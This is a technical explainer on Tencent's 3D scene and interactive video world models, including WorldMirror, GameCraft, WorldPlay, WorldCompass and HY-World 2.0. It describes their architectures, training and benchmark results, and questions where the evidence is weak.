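A phone with a depth sensor, for example, records more than colours, and a robot often has a record of where its camera was. WorldMirror converts all such data into tokens. A camera pose consists of four numbers for the direction and three for the position, and a small network turns these into one token. Before that, a program rescales every position t to

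t′ = (t − c)/α

where c is the centre of the scene and α the largest distance from a camera to that centre, so that a cupboard and a cathedral give numbers in the same range. A second token holds the focal length and image centre of the lens. A depth map has a value for every pixel, so it becomes a whole grid of tokens, which the network adds to the matching tokens of the picture. The input for each picture is therefore

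T = [T_pose, T_lens, T_image + T_depth].

Appending the depth tokens instead of adding them would double the length of the list, and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of that length.

Most users have only some of these measurements, or none. The training program therefore sets each of the three kinds of extra data to zero half the time, independently of the others, so all eight combinations occur equally often. Liu and colleagues tested other rates on 7-Scenes, a set of indoor scans. When the extra data was always present in training, the average error was 0.015 with full data and 0.068 with pictures alone, the most common case. Setting the extra data to zero half the time raised the first error slightly, to 0.018, but cut the second to 0.044.

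In a single pass, the network predicts a 3D point for each pixel, depth maps, surface normals, camera poses with lens data, and splats. The attention layers work partly within each picture and partly across all pictures, and a separate decoder produces each kind of output.

Training has two phases. In the first, the network learns over 100 passes through the data to use the extra measurements and to predict points, depth, cameras and normals. Many training scenes have no measured normals, so a program derives them from the depth maps by fitting small planes. In the second phase, Liu and colleagues freeze everything learned so far and train only the splat decoder, for 50 passes. The first phase took about 42 hours and the second about 28, on 32 Nvidia H20 chips.

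Training is split into two phases because splats are trained to look right, and a misplaced splat can still improve a rendering from one angle. If all the decoders train at once, that pressure makes the geometry less accurate. In a comparison with equal training steps, the two-phase method reduced the average error on NRGBD, another set of indoor scenes, from 0.084 to 0.041, and slightly improved the rendered images on DL3DV, from 20.31 to 20.92 decibels. The splat decoder also has to render views that were not among its input pictures, which penalises splats that look right from only one side.

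### How accurate WorldMirror was

With pictures alone, WorldMirror's average error on 7-Scenes was 0.043, slightly lower than VGGT's 0.046. On NRGBD, a rival network called π³ was clearly better, at 0.026 compared with WorldMirror's 0.041. Adding poses, lens data and depth cut WorldMirror's errors to 0.018 on 7-Scenes and 0.016 on NRGBD, a much larger difference than the choice of network made. This matters for generated scenes, because a system that chose the camera path already has the exact poses.

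Some wrong measurements do more harm than others. On 7-Scenes, camera poses rotated by 20 degrees still cut the error by about half compared with using no poses. On DTU, a set of scanned objects, lens values set to 0.6 times their true size raised the error from 0.98 without any extra data to 2.69. Focal length, one of these lens values, had also caused trouble in HunyuanWorld 1.0's panoramas.

Producing all five kinds of output on one H20 chip took 0.3 seconds for 4 pictures and 8.1 seconds for 64. Splats made in a single pass from 32 pictures of a RealEstate scene scored 25.14 decibels, compared with 19.96 for AnySplat, an earlier one-pass method. When Liu and colleagues then fitted these splats to the pictures for 1,000 steps, in the manner of Kerbl and colleagues, the score rose to 27.79 in 23 seconds. The improvement is well worth the extra time when the result isn't needed immediately.

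WorldMirror performs less well on moving scenes and street traffic, which were rare in its training data. It accepts only images of about 300 to 700 pixels and cannot process thousands of them at once. *HY-World 2.0* adds that the training did not force WorldMirror's depth maps and normals to agree.

### Joining the three ideas

By October 2025, Tencent had HunyuanWorld 1.0 to show a scene in every direction from one point, Voyager to generate views from elsewhere, and WorldMirror to turn many views into geometry. HY-World 2.0 uses all three ideas in that order. It starts with a panorama, generates extra views along camera paths leading away from the centre, and passes both, with the known camera poses, to a new version of WorldMirror.

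Voyager generated its own depth maps, whereas in HY-World 2.0 one model generates the views and WorldMirror estimates their depth. The view generator is an upgraded version of WorldStereo, a different Tencent video model. A planning program now chooses the camera paths, which Voyager's users had to supply. Guo and colleagues kept the fitting stage and used WorldMirror's depth maps as the starting points for the splats.

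## Tencent's real-time video models: GameCraft, HY-World 1.5 and WorldCompass, 2025 to early 2026

While building its 3D scene models, Tencent also worked on online video models, which store no scene. The first, Hunyuan-GameCraft, appeared in June 2025. HY-World 1.5 followed in December, with a model called WorldPlay at its core, and in February 2026 Tencent published WorldCompass, a method for training WorldPlay further.

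### GameCraft: a million clips of other people's games

Like Voyager, GameCraft starts from Tencent's general video generator, HunyuanVideo. *Hunyuan-GameCraft* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained it on recordings of more than 100 big-budget games, including *Assassin's Creed* and *Cyberpunk 2077*. A program cut the recordings into over a million six-second clips, and a network estimated the camera's path in each one. Players mostly walk forwards, so the team also ran clips in reverse to give the model more examples of walking backwards.

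The team added about 3,000 sequences rendered from 3D models, for which the camera path is known exactly. A model trained only on this rendered footage followed commands most accurately, with a rotation error of 0.17, but its videos were the least realistic. Training only on gameplay footage gave livelier video and a rotation error of 0.27. Mixing one part rendered footage with five parts gameplay gave an error of 0.20 and more realistic video than either source alone.

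GameCraft doesn't process key presses as such. A program first converts them into a camera movement

a = (d_move, d_turn, α, β)

where d_move and d_turn are the directions in which the camera moves and turns, and α and β are the two speeds. The forward key sets d_move to straight ahead, and a larger α turns a walk into a run. Because the speeds are continuous, the model can also produce movements that fall between two keys. From this movement the program works out the camera's pose in every frame, and from the pose the line of sight through each pixel, written as six numbers. A small network compresses these numbers to the size of the video's latent grid and adds them to it.

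The model generates 33 frames at a time, about 1.3 seconds of video. For each new chunk, it receives some noise-free earlier video and pure noise in place of the frames to be generated. A mask marks the earlier video with 1 and the frames to be generated with 0.

The model follows commands well when given only the last frame of the earlier video, but the picture deteriorates after several chunks. Supplying the whole previous clip keeps the picture stable, but the model then tends to continue the previous movement, because clips in the training footage usually did so. Li and colleagues therefore supplied one earlier clip in 70 per cent of training cases, a single frame in 25 per cent and several clips in 5 per cent. The rotation error was 0.20 with this mixture, compared with 0.22 with single frames and 0.30 with clips.

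The full model produces one frame every four seconds. A step-distilled version reaches 6.6 frames a second but loses about a third of the motion in the scene. Li and colleagues call this real-time, but the video is meant to run at 25 frames a second, so a player would wait five seconds for each 1.3 seconds of play.

The successor, *Hunyuan-GameCraft-2* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025 and runs at 16 frames a second, though at 480p instead of 720p. It also lets the player type instructions such as "open the door" or "draw a torch". Training footage that shows a clear before and after is scarce, so the team created some. For a snowfall, an image editor adds snow to a picture of a dry street, and a video model generates the transition. GameCraft-2 conditions each chunk on the video's first frame and a window of recent ones, so a door that the player opened and left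 behind will eventually drop out of the frames the model uses.

### WorldPlay: which key, and where the camera is

WorldPlay tackles this forgetting. Several of its developers had also worked on WorldMirror, and the design relies on knowing where the camera is.

A key press alone doesn't record the camera's position. "Forward" might mean half a metre in a kitchen and ten metres over a mountain range, which is convenient for the player because the model can choose a step that suits the scene. Camera poses do record position, but they are hard to train on because their scale varies between training scenes. *WorldPlay* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses both. The keys adjust the network's layers through the same channel as the noise level, and the poses enter the attention layers, where they describe how each view lies relative to the others. If the player supplies only keys, a program converts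 each one into a fixed step or turn and adds these up, so ten steps forward and ten back lead to the starting pose.

In a test on short videos, the position error was 0.615 with keys alone, 0.287 with poses alone and 0.113 with both.

### How old frames return

WorldPlay generates video in chunks of 16 frames, each two thirds of a second long. Attending to every earlier frame would take more computation as the game went on, so a program selects a few earlier chunks for each new one. It takes the three most recent chunks, which keep the motion smooth, and one older chunk that showed much of the same view from a nearby camera position. It also always includes the first chunk.

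In the earlier example of the red armchair, the three recent chunks cover only two seconds, so they show only corridor when the player turns back towards the room. Only the older chunk shows the armchair. The size of the set and the time needed per chunk stay the same however long the session lasts.

Retrieving the right chunk was not enough. Video networks label each frame with its place in time, and frames influence each other less as their labels move apart. If the model is generating chunk 40 and the armchair is in chunk 5, the two are 35 chunks apart, and in a longer session the distance can exceed any in the training data. Sun and colleagues therefore relabel the selected chunks each time so that the old one always counts as recent. On long videos, before distillation, this raised the PSNR from 14.03 to 16.27 decibels and cut the position error from 1.341 to 0.991.

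The model also needs training examples in which the camera returns to places it has already shown. Sun and colleagues used 320,000 clips, including 170,000 that invited players recorded in commercial games. Another 60,000 came from the DL3DV dataset. Its original videos had too little variety of movement, so the team reconstructed the scenes in 3D and rendered new videos along paths that return to earlier spots. The rest came from Unreal Engine and from real-world videos with few people or cars.

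### Making it fast without losing the memory

Distillation cuts the number of times WorldPlay runs its network for each chunk from 100 to four. The final model learned from a teacher, a slower diffusion model that processes a stretch of video as a whole, so later frames can influence earlier ones. A live model can't do that because the later frames don't exist yet.

In each training round, the fast model generates four chunks. The program adds noise to them, and the teacher estimates what the clean video should look like. A second network, trained on the fast model's own output, does the same. The difference between the two estimates shows how to change the fast model to make its videos more like the teacher's.

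In a method they call context forcing, Sun and colleagues give the teacher the same earlier chunks as the fast model, leaving out only the four chunks under assessment. Without this shared context, the teacher's corrections could pull the fast model away from what it had retrieved. For example, if the fast model correctly drew a red armchair from an old chunk, a teacher without that chunk could just as easily draw a blue one. When the two sets of chunks did not match, training failed and the pictures collapsed.

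With four passes, WorldPlay still generated only 2.8 frames a second. Splitting the diffusion network across several chips and using less precise numbers raised this to 3.8. Doing the same for the decoder raised it to 16, so the decoder had been the main bottleneck. Sending out frames in small batches while the rest were still decoding brought it to 24. WorldPlay reaches that speed at 720p on eight Nvidia H800 data-centre chips.

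### Walking out and back

To test consistency, Sun and colleagues sent the camera along a path of at least 250 frames and back the same way, then compared each return frame with its counterpart on the way out. In a separate 61-frame test, they compared the output with real video. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

| Model | Runs live | PSNR, 61 frames | PSNR on return | Rotation error on return | Position error on return |
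|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPlay | yes | 21.92 | 18.94 | 0.332 | 0.797 |
| WorldPlay before distillation | no | 21.27 | 16.27 | 0.611 | 0.991 |
| Gen3C | no | 21.68 | 15.37 | 0.357 | 0.979 |
| VMem | no | 19.97 | 12.77 | 0.748 | 1.547 |
| GameCraft | no | 21.05 | 10.09 | 2.497 | 3.291 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | yes | 17.26 | 9.57 | 2.125 | 2.742 |

Over 61 frames, GameCraft scores less than one decibel below WorldPlay. On the return trip, its typical pixel error is about 31 per cent of the brightness range, compared with 11 per cent for WorldPlay, so it has effectively generated a different scene. Distillation made WorldPlay more consistent as well as faster, because the teacher model was better than the model it replaced.

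Gen3C stores a 3D cache, much as Voyager does, and still comes second. Sun and colleagues attribute this to errors in its depth estimates, which distort what the cache returns. WorldPlay also beat Voyager on the WorldScore benchmark, scoring about five points higher for 3D consistency (86.43) and three higher for camera control (88.76), though Voyager followed the text descriptions better. Tencent ran all of these tests, but the results are good evidence that well-chosen old frames can serve as a memory without stored geometry.

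That memory has limits. Sun and colleagues say the model can generate about 30 seconds of video. Choosing old frames by field of view can also fail when something blocks the view. A camera in the corridor may point at the armchair and overlap well with a view from inside the room, but it recorded only the wall between the corridor and the room.

### WorldCompass: rewarding the right movement

WorldPlay learned to follow commands by imitating video, so its training did not directly penalise wrong turns. When a player combined several movements, such as walking diagonally while turning, the model carried out only about 20 per cent of the commands correctly. *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained it further with reinforcement learning.

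The program generates a video up to a certain chunk, then produces 16 versions of the next one and scores them. Because all 16 share the same past, differences in score come from the new chunk alone. Sharing the past also reduces computation, since one video with 16 endings needs about 31 chunks, while 16 separate videos of 16 chunks each would need 256. Scoring whole videos instead lowered the accuracy on combined commands to 12 per cent, because one score for a long video doesn't identify which commands the model got wrong.

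Each version receives two scores. For the first, a 3D reconstruction network estimates how the camera moved, and a program checks whether that matches the command. For the second, a model trained on human preferences rates how good the pictures look. The program expresses each score as a distance from the group's average, in standard deviations, and combines them into a weight

r = ½ + ½·clip[(⅔·a_move + ⅓·a_look)/2, −1, 1]

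where clip cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1. A version that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in movement and average in looks gets r = 0.75. The training then shifts the model towards versions with a high r and away from those with a low one.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for movement, picture quality fell sharply. Rewarding only appearance produced attractive scenes that hardly moved, and accuracy dropped to 11.5 per cent.

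With both rewards, accuracy on combined commands in videos of 381 frames rose from 19.7 to 54.8 per cent, and on single commands from 64.3 to 76.6 per cent. Scores for visual quality also improved. Training took three days on 64 H20 chips. These are large gains, but Wang and colleagues measured them with the same two kinds of score they had trained the model to raise. They had no reliable score for memory or gradual loss of quality, so the rewards covered neither. They kept the training short because longer runs made the pictures deteriorate.

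### What outside tests found

*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, compared 20 models on 158 navigation tasks. HY-World 1.5 followed movement commands best, scoring 87.5, compared with 73.3 for Google's Genie 3 and 67.8 for GameCraft. It also scored highest for returning to an earlier view after real movement. It did poorly at keeping a character steady in the frame, ranking eighth of 11 world models, which matters for any game in which the player sees the hero from behind.

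A test of memory also gave a mixed result. *MBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff at Tencent's WeChat, moved the camera until an object was out of sight, waited, and moved it back. Among the six models that accept movement commands, WorldPlay scored highest on both measures of spatial consistency and on recognising the same person again. Another measure tested whether things that should change while out of view, such as melting ice, had done so. WorldPlay scored 49.5 on it, while Yume 1.5, which has much weaker spatial memory, scored 97.9. WorldPlay's memory is the likely explanation, since an old frame brings back the old state along with the old layout. Infinite-World and Matrix-Game 3.0, the next best on spatial consistency, also scored low on this measure.

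*Infinite-World* (2026) reports a user study in which participants ranked the paper's own model first overall and HY-World 1.5 second, although HY-World 1.5 was slightly better at following commands. Long videos remain a problem for the whole field. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten interactive models on videos of 10 to 60 seconds and found that memory deteriorated more sharply than anything else as the videos grew longer.

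### Why a good game model is a poor surveyor

In the *HY-World 2.0* report, Tencent tested both versions' camera control more strictly, using 100 images unlike the training data and difficult camera paths. The test measured how far the generated view strayed from the requested one, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Rotation error | Position error | Error along the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
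| Gen3C | 0.944 | 1.580 | 2.789 |
| SEVA | 1.690 | 1.578 | 2.879 |
| WorldPlay | 3.481 | 1.288 | 2.722 |
| WorldPlay with WorldCompass | 3.452 | 1.068 | 2.379 |

WorldPlay had the largest rotation error of the models tested, about seven times that of WorldStereo 2.0, the view generator the report introduced. WorldPlay's position error was lower than Gen3C's and SEVA's. WorldCompass reduced the position error by 17 per cent but left the rotation error almost unchanged. Its reward checks whether the camera turned the right way by more than one degree, but not how far it turned, so the reward did little to encourage exact angles.

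The test comes from Tencent, WorldPlay's own developer, which chose it for a different task, generating views for 3D reconstruction. It doesn't contradict the first place in *WBench*, where the models carried out ordinary game movements. A player who turns 85 degrees instead of 90 corrects the angle with the mouse without noticing, but a reconstruction program that relies on the planned 90 degrees misplaces a wall four metres away by about 35 centimetres.

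This difference in purpose helps explain why Tencent kept both lines. The *HY-World 2.0* report calls version 1.0 "offline 3D-based world generation" and version 1.5 "online video-based world generation". It cites 3D consistency as the strength of the first and real-time interaction as the strength of the second. Version 2.0 continues the offline line despite its higher number. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), published in October, continues the online line with a model that accepts typed instructions and camera commands in the same session.

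Sun and colleagues also combined the two lines by feeding WorldPlay's videos into a reconstruction network from the WorldMirror work, which produced point clouds of the generated places.

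## HY-World 2.0, April 2026: from a prompt to consistent views of a scene

HY-World 2.0 builds a scene in four stages. HY-Pano 2.0 turns the user's text or picture into a panorama. WorldNav works out the rough shape of the place and plans camera paths through it. WorldStereo 2.0 generates pictures along those paths to show what the panorama could not. WorldMirror 2.0 then estimates the depth of the pictures, and a program fits splats to them and computes a mesh. Someone who already has many photographs or a video of a real place can start with WorldMirror 2.0.

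Suppose the user has a single photograph of a small town square, with a green van in front of a bakery and an alley leading off to the left. The photograph does not show the far side of the van, most of the alley, or the half of the square behind the photographer.

### Placing the photograph without knowing the camera

HunyuanWorld 1.0 had to estimate a photograph's focal length before it could place the picture on the panorama, and a wrong estimate distorted everything around it. HY-Pano 2.0 has no such step. An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent grid, and each part of the grid becomes a token. The panorama starts as a second grid, filled with noise, which the program also turns into tokens. It joins the two lists,

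T = [T_photo, T_panorama],

and a diffusion transformer processes them as one sequence. In every layer, attention can carry information from any part of the photograph to any part of the panorama.

The network learns from training examples which parts of a panorama correspond to which parts of a photograph. It also has to learn how shapes change between the two. The top edge of the bakery's sign is straight in the photograph, but it becomes a curve in the flat rectangle of a panorama because it is above eye level.

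This makes the system easier to use with pictures from unknown cameras, or with paintings, which have no camera. But the network redraws the photograph instead of copying its pixels into place, so the lettering on the bakery's sign may change slightly.

*MoVerse* (2026), a paper on a video world model that also starts from a panorama, likewise criticizes methods that assume known camera data as less robust on ordinary photographs. Its own method still projects the photograph but first aligns it to a standard orientation, which offers an alternative to learning the whole placement from examples.

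For training data, the Tencent team combined real panoramas with scenes rendered in Unreal Engine. They removed panoramas with visible stitching errors or visible camera equipment.

Suppose a town hall stands behind the photographer, so that the edge of the panorama cuts through its front wall. HY-Pano 2.0 closes this seam much as HunyuanWorld 1.0 did, by extending each edge of the latent grid with a copied strip from the opposite one. After decoding, the program blends the pixels along the edges:

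c = (1 − s)·a + s·b

where a and b are the two versions of a pixel's colour and s rises from 0 to 1 across the strip. If the wall has a brightness of 100 in one version and 108 in the other, it is 104 halfway across.

### Better panoramas from pictures, mixed results from text

In *HY-World 2.0*, the team compared the new panorama model with the old one and with two other systems for each kind of input. They again used CLIP and Q-Align, which this time rated aesthetics as well as quality. Q-Align rated each panorama twice, once as a flat rectangle and once as 12 ordinary views cut from it. Higher scores are better.

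| Measure | From text: HY-World 1.0 | From text: HY-Pano 2.0 | From a picture: HY-World 1.0 | From a picture: HY-Pano 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.250 | 0.258 | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Quality, ordinary views | 3.992 | 4.103 | 3.317 | 4.026 |
| Quality, whole panorama | 4.493 | 4.403 | 4.076 | 4.277 |
| Aesthetics, ordinary views | 3.404 | 3.376 | 2.638 | 3.208 |
| Aesthetics, whole panorama | 4.186 | 4.247 | 3.767 | 4.056 |

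HY-Pano 2.0 scored best on all five measures when it started from a picture, but on only three when it started from text. Starting from text, HY-World 1.0 beat it on the quality of the whole panorama and the aesthetics of the ordinary views. DiT360, a panorama model from outside Tencent, also beat it on whole-panorama quality, with a score of 4.436.

The ordinary views matter more for building a scene, because the later stages cut the panorama into such views before using it. On these views, the quality score for picture prompts rose from 3.317 to 4.026, by far the largest quality gain in the table. Text prompts need no projection, so this fits the view that the projection step had limited version 1.0. But Guo and colleagues also enlarged the model and its training data, and they report no separate test of each change.

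None of these scores measures distortion directly. *Squaring-the-Sphere* (2026), a paper on another panorama generator, tests for it more specifically by having a vision-language model rate whether each of four eye-level views (front, right, back and left) could have come from a normal camera. Wavy lines and melted objects lower the score, and a separate test covers the areas near the top and bottom of the panorama. Such faults matter in HY-World 2.0 because the next stage estimates depth from the panorama, so wavy lines on a wall may distort the wall's 3D shape.

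### A rough model of the square

To work out where the camera can go, WorldNav cuts the panorama into 42 views and estimates the depth of each with a network called MoGe-2. It then solves one large least-squares problem to make the 42 depth maps consistent. MoGe-2 normally uses 12 views. The extra views improve the geometry but require more computation, which the team moved to the GPU.

The result is a point cloud of everything visible from the centre of the square. The program removes the sky, which has no meaningful distance, and deletes points at sudden jumps in depth. Otherwise, stray points would hang in the air between the edge of the van and the bakery wall. The later stages use the same cloud, so an error in the bakery's size or position affects the whole scene.

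WorldNav also makes a coarse mesh from the panorama and its depths to check whether the camera would hit anything. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, then identifies the landmarks and obstacles, and the segmentation network SAM 3 traces their outlines. WorldNav combines the outlines with the point cloud to locate the van in 3D.

Finally, it needs a map of the ground where the camera can travel. The program Recast Navigation computes this walkable surface, or navigation mesh, and WorldNav repairs it in three ways. It moves misplaced corners down to the ground, trims the edges to keep the camera away from obstacles, and builds bridges between areas that should connect. For example, if the van's shadow has split the cobbles into two patches, a bridge lets the camera cross between them.

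### Up to 35 camera paths

WorldNav plans five kinds of path, all starting at the centre of the panorama, and writes a text instruction for each to guide the view generator.

Up to nine regular paths give a general view of the square from positions away from the centre. WorldNav splits the panorama into three 120-degree views and places a target straight ahead in each, at the view's median depth. If half the pixels in the view of the bakery are less than 8 metres away, the target is 8 metres away. One path climbs 45 degrees around the target while the camera stays pointed at it, and two others swing up to 120 degrees to the left and right. The system generates the climbing path first because its overview helps keep the background consistent in the other two. A full swing at 8 metres would end about 14 metres from where it began, so it may run into a wall in a small square. WorldNav checks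 for such collisions and discards paths that would barely move the camera.

Up to five surrounding paths circle the most prominent objects. For the van, WorldNav tests 72 positions on a circle, one every 5 degrees, and keeps those the camera can occupy. It joins them into an arc, cuts off ends that stray too far from the circle, and finds the shortest walkable route to the nearer end. Larger objects get wider circles so that they fit in the picture. The van's far side is now in view, unless the van is too close to the bakery for a camera to fit behind it.

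WorldNav plans up to ten reconstruction-aware camera paths to cover gaps that would spoil the 3D scene. In the coarse mesh, a gap behind the van appears as long, thin triangles stretched from the van's edge to the bakery wall. WorldNav finds these triangles by their proportions, groups them and links each group to the nearest landmark. It then chooses a position with a clear view of the gap and moves the camera around it.

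Wandering paths lead toward the edges of the scene. WorldNav divides the walkable surface into eight wedge-shaped sectors and finds the farthest reachable point in a sector. There are at most three wandering paths, and one might lead into the alley, where the distant walls cover only a few pixels of the panorama.

The eight possible aerial paths add views from above. They repeat the surrounding and wandering paths with the camera pitched by 45 degrees, or less if the view would cut into the mesh.

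The walkable surface comes from the panorama, so it covers only the ground visible there. If the alley bends, WorldNav can send the camera to the bend but has no map of what lies beyond it.

Guo and colleagues judged the paths only by eye. They built scenes from the panorama alone, then added one or two kinds of path at a time. Regular paths removed most of the large faults but left the sides and backs of a car, a cabin and an arcade machine incomplete. Surrounding and reconstruction-aware paths filled these in. Wandering paths sharpened distant walls and floors, and aerial paths improved the view from above. These results support the explanation of each path's purpose. But every step also added pictures, and the team did not compare WorldNav with the same number of simpler paths, so it is unclear how much the careful planning contributed.

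*VALERANT* (Qiao, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a system that explores a scene without generating a panorama or making a complete plan. At each step, a video model generates the results of five possible moves, and a mapping program reconstructs the space shown in each video. The system then makes the collision-free move that best combines new space with forward progress. Qiao and colleagues compared scenes that their system and HY-World 2.0 built from the same picture, and found their own more coherent in shape and appearance across viewpoints. However, they were testing their own method, and a comparison of two whole systems cannot show which stage made the difference. HY-World 2.0's panorama is a plausible weak point, because the system takes both its camera paths and its measure of distance from that one image.

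### Why keyframes are sharper than video

WorldStereo 2.0 generates the views along the planned paths. It upgrades the model that Zhang, Cao and colleagues presented in *WorldStereo* in March 2026. That model generates several clips of moderate length and uses a shared memory to keep them consistent, because one very long video of the whole square would take a great deal of computation and lose picture quality. Extending a video piece by piece would accumulate errors and follow the camera path less precisely. WorldStereo 2.0 keeps the shared memory but replaces the clips with sets of keyframes.

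The reason is how video models compress time. A clip in WorldStereo 1.0 has 81 frames, which are compressed into 21 latent slices, one for the first frame and one for every four frames after that. If the camera swings 90 degrees around the van during the clip, neighbouring frames differ by little more than one degree, so four of them fit into a slice without much loss. Dozens of the frames are also nearly identical, so they add little to a 3D reconstruction.

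If the camera moves faster to cover more of the square, the four frames stored in one slice differ more, and the decoder blurs or bends the van's wheels and windows.

WorldStereo 2.0 instead encodes each keyframe in its own latent slice, so the compression cannot blur frames together. Twenty-one keyframes, 4.5 degrees apart, cover the same 90-degree swing with the same amount of latent data.

Most video models already encode the first frame of a clip on its own, as a still image, to preserve its detail. Guo and colleagues applied this procedure to every keyframe, so they did not have to design a new encoder. Since the keyframes no longer depend on one another during encoding and decoding, several chips can process them in parallel.

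The keyframes would look jerky if played as video, but the next stage needs varied views more than smooth motion. *Pano2World* (2026), a paper on turning indoor panoramas into 3D scenes, also criticises ordinary video generation for adding redundant frames. It lists the separate step of turning video into 3D as another drawback, and HY-World 2.0 still needs that step.

### More accurate camera movement

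WorldStereo 2.0 uses two kinds of guidance to make the camera follow a path: the line of sight through each pixel, as in GameCraft, and a point cloud drawn from each requested position, as in Voyager. If the drawing shows the van's front wheel near the left edge, the generated keyframe should show it there too. A small separate network feeds this guidance into the main diffusion model.

Guo and colleagues tested camera control in WorldStereo 1.0 and 2.0, both without their memories, using the same test they ran on WorldPlay. The rotation error fell from 0.762 in version 1.0 to 0.492 in version 2.0, the position error from 1.245 to 0.968, and the error along the whole path from 2.141 to 1.768. Version 2.0 also had better picture quality than two view generators from outside Tencent, with a Q-Align score of 4.205 compared with 3.353 for Gen3C and 3.232 for SEVA.

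These errors can't be compared with the much lower ones in the *WorldStereo* paper, because that paper used easier paths. Gen3C's rotation error, for example, was 0.220 in that paper and 0.944 in the new test.

Keyframes alone improved camera control only a little. Switching to the new encoder without changing the main network reduced the position error to 1.149 and the error along the whole path to 2.027. The rotation error stayed almost the same, at 0.768, and the quality score dropped slightly. This is unsurprising because the network had learned to work with compressed video. Retraining the whole network lowered the rotation error to 0.578 but raised the path error to 2.245. It also made the pictures' style drift, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

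The team got their best result, a final rotation error of 0.492, by retraining only part of the network. They froze the cross-attention layers, which bring in the text prompt, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In a user study, the visual quality score rose from 46 per cent with the old video encoder to 64 per cent. However, the team did not retrain the main network with the old encoder for comparison, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from keyframes and how much from retraining.

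### A memory for the shape of the square

Even with accurate camera movement, two paths can show different versions of the same square. If the bakery has two upstairs windows along one path and three along another, the reconstruction cannot match both. WorldStereo 2.0 has two kinds of memory to prevent such contradictions.

The first, called global-geometric memory, is the panoramic point cloud. The program draws it from each camera position on a path, so every path is based on the same walls, ground and van. The point cloud had already guided the camera, but the diffusion model used it only as a hint, so even a perfect reconstruction of the square had little effect on the shapes in the generated pictures.

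Zhang and colleagues had met this problem in the first version. They retrained the model with a larger cloud,

P_global = [P_reference, P_other],

which adds points from other views to those from the starting picture. In training, the other points show surfaces that the starting picture doesn't, and a model that follows them can reproduce the real video more closely. The model therefore learns to take the cloud seriously.

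The model must not rely completely on the point cloud, because depth estimates for a generated scene contain errors. The team therefore deliberately damaged some of the training data for WorldStereo 2.0. They reduced the resolution of half the depth maps, which makes the edges of objects bleed into the background, and slightly blurred another 10 per cent of samples to create floating points. For half the real-world samples, they left errors in the depth estimates uncorrected. When they distorted the cloud more strongly, the model stopped relying on the geometry, and its views along different paths no longer agreed.

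In version 1.0, WorldMirror reconstructed every finished clip, and the program added the new points to the cloud. Version 2.0 uses the panoramic cloud from WorldNav as its global cloud. This avoids a reconstruction after every path, but the cloud contains no points for the far side of the van.

### A memory for details

Those details come from the second memory, a store of pictures with their camera poses. It starts with ordinary views cut from the panorama, and the program adds the new keyframes after each path. Before generating the next path, the program looks for the stored pictures whose fields of view overlap most in 3D with those of the requested views.

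Suppose the model generates a dented sliding door on the far side of the van as the camera follows the path around it. When the camera later views that side from an aerial path, the program retrieves the earlier keyframe, and the model can copy the dent. The order of the paths therefore matters. In a test of WorldStereo 1.0 on ten panoramas with four fixed kinds of movement, about 45 per cent of the retrieved pictures came from earlier generated clips and the rest from the panorama.

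The two versions use the retrieved pictures differently, but both place the retrieved picture beside the one to be generated, as halves of a single wide picture. In latent form, each half has width W, so the pair has width 2W. Both halves also carry the same time label. If the model is generating keyframe 7, the retrieved view of the dented door is also labeled as moment 7, which gives the network a simple cue for where to look.

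The alternative is to add the retrieved pictures to the sequence as extra moments. But they may come from different paths and in no particular order, whereas a video model is designed for sequences in which each moment follows from the last.

WorldStereo 1.0 processed the pairs in a separate branch of 20 layers, which the team trained from scratch. Each pair could attend only to itself. The branch also received a coloured map of every pixel's 3D position, to show which parts of the two pictures matched. Zhang and colleagues trained both memories in 60 hours on 64 Nvidia H20 chips.

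Version 2.0 drops the separate branch and puts the pairs directly into the main network, where every picture on a path can now attend to every retrieved picture. This takes more computation, so the program retrieves only the few most relevant pictures instead of finding a partner for each new one. Version 2.0 also drops the position maps. A small network instead turns each camera pose into a token, as in WorldMirror, and adds the token to the picture.

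Training this memory requires several videos of the same place, which are hard to find. The team therefore took the retrieved and target pictures from the same video, overlapping them in time by 30 to 90 per cent. This left some retrieved pictures outside the target path, as they would be in real use. For Unreal Engine scenes, the team could render several paths through each place. They also blurred, recoloured and cropped some retrieved pictures to make the model robust to flaws in its own earlier output.

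### How much the memories helped

Guo and colleagues tested the memories by comparing generated pictures with real ones. Higher PSNR is better, and lower errors are better.

| Version of WorldStereo 2.0 | PSNR | Rotation error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera control only | 16.13 | 0.396 | 0.053 |
| With both memories | 20.94 | 0.407 | 0.047 |
| With further training changes | 21.06 | 0.329 | 0.042 |
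| The same, but retrieved views joined in time | 19.83 | 0.545 | 0.087 |
| Side by side again, with twice the batch size | 21.63 | 0.296 | 0.036 |
| After distillation to four steps | 21.84 | 0.316 | 0.052 |

Adding both memories raised the PSNR by almost 5 decibels, which means the typical pixel error fell from about 16 per cent of the brightness range to 9 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected because the model had extra pictures of the real place, but the size of the gain shows that it could use them.

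The team added both memories at once, so their figures don't show how much each contributed. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier test of WorldStereo 1.0, the point cloud raised the PSNR from 14.64 to 17.45, about three quarters of the total gain, and the retrieved pictures raised it further to 18.40. But the two memories work differently in version 2.0, so their shares may have changed.

The test of side-by-side pairs is clearer because it changed only how the pictures were arranged. When the team joined the retrieved pictures along the time axis instead of side by side, the PSNR fell from 21.06 to 19.83 and the position error doubled.

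The deliberate damage to the training data is harder to judge, because this test used clean data and could not show whether the damage improves robustness. Adding damaged point clouds and then damaged retrieved pictures lowered the PSNR in two steps, from 21.56 to 20.86. Guo and colleagues accept this loss because they consider the damage necessary for robustness, which is reasonable for a model that will work from its own imperfect pictures.

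### Four steps instead of forty

The full diffusion model is slow, so the team distilled it into a faster one with the method used for WorldPlay, in which a slower teacher and a second network guide the fast model's training. The second network has to track the fast model's changing output, so it is updated five times for each update of the fast model.

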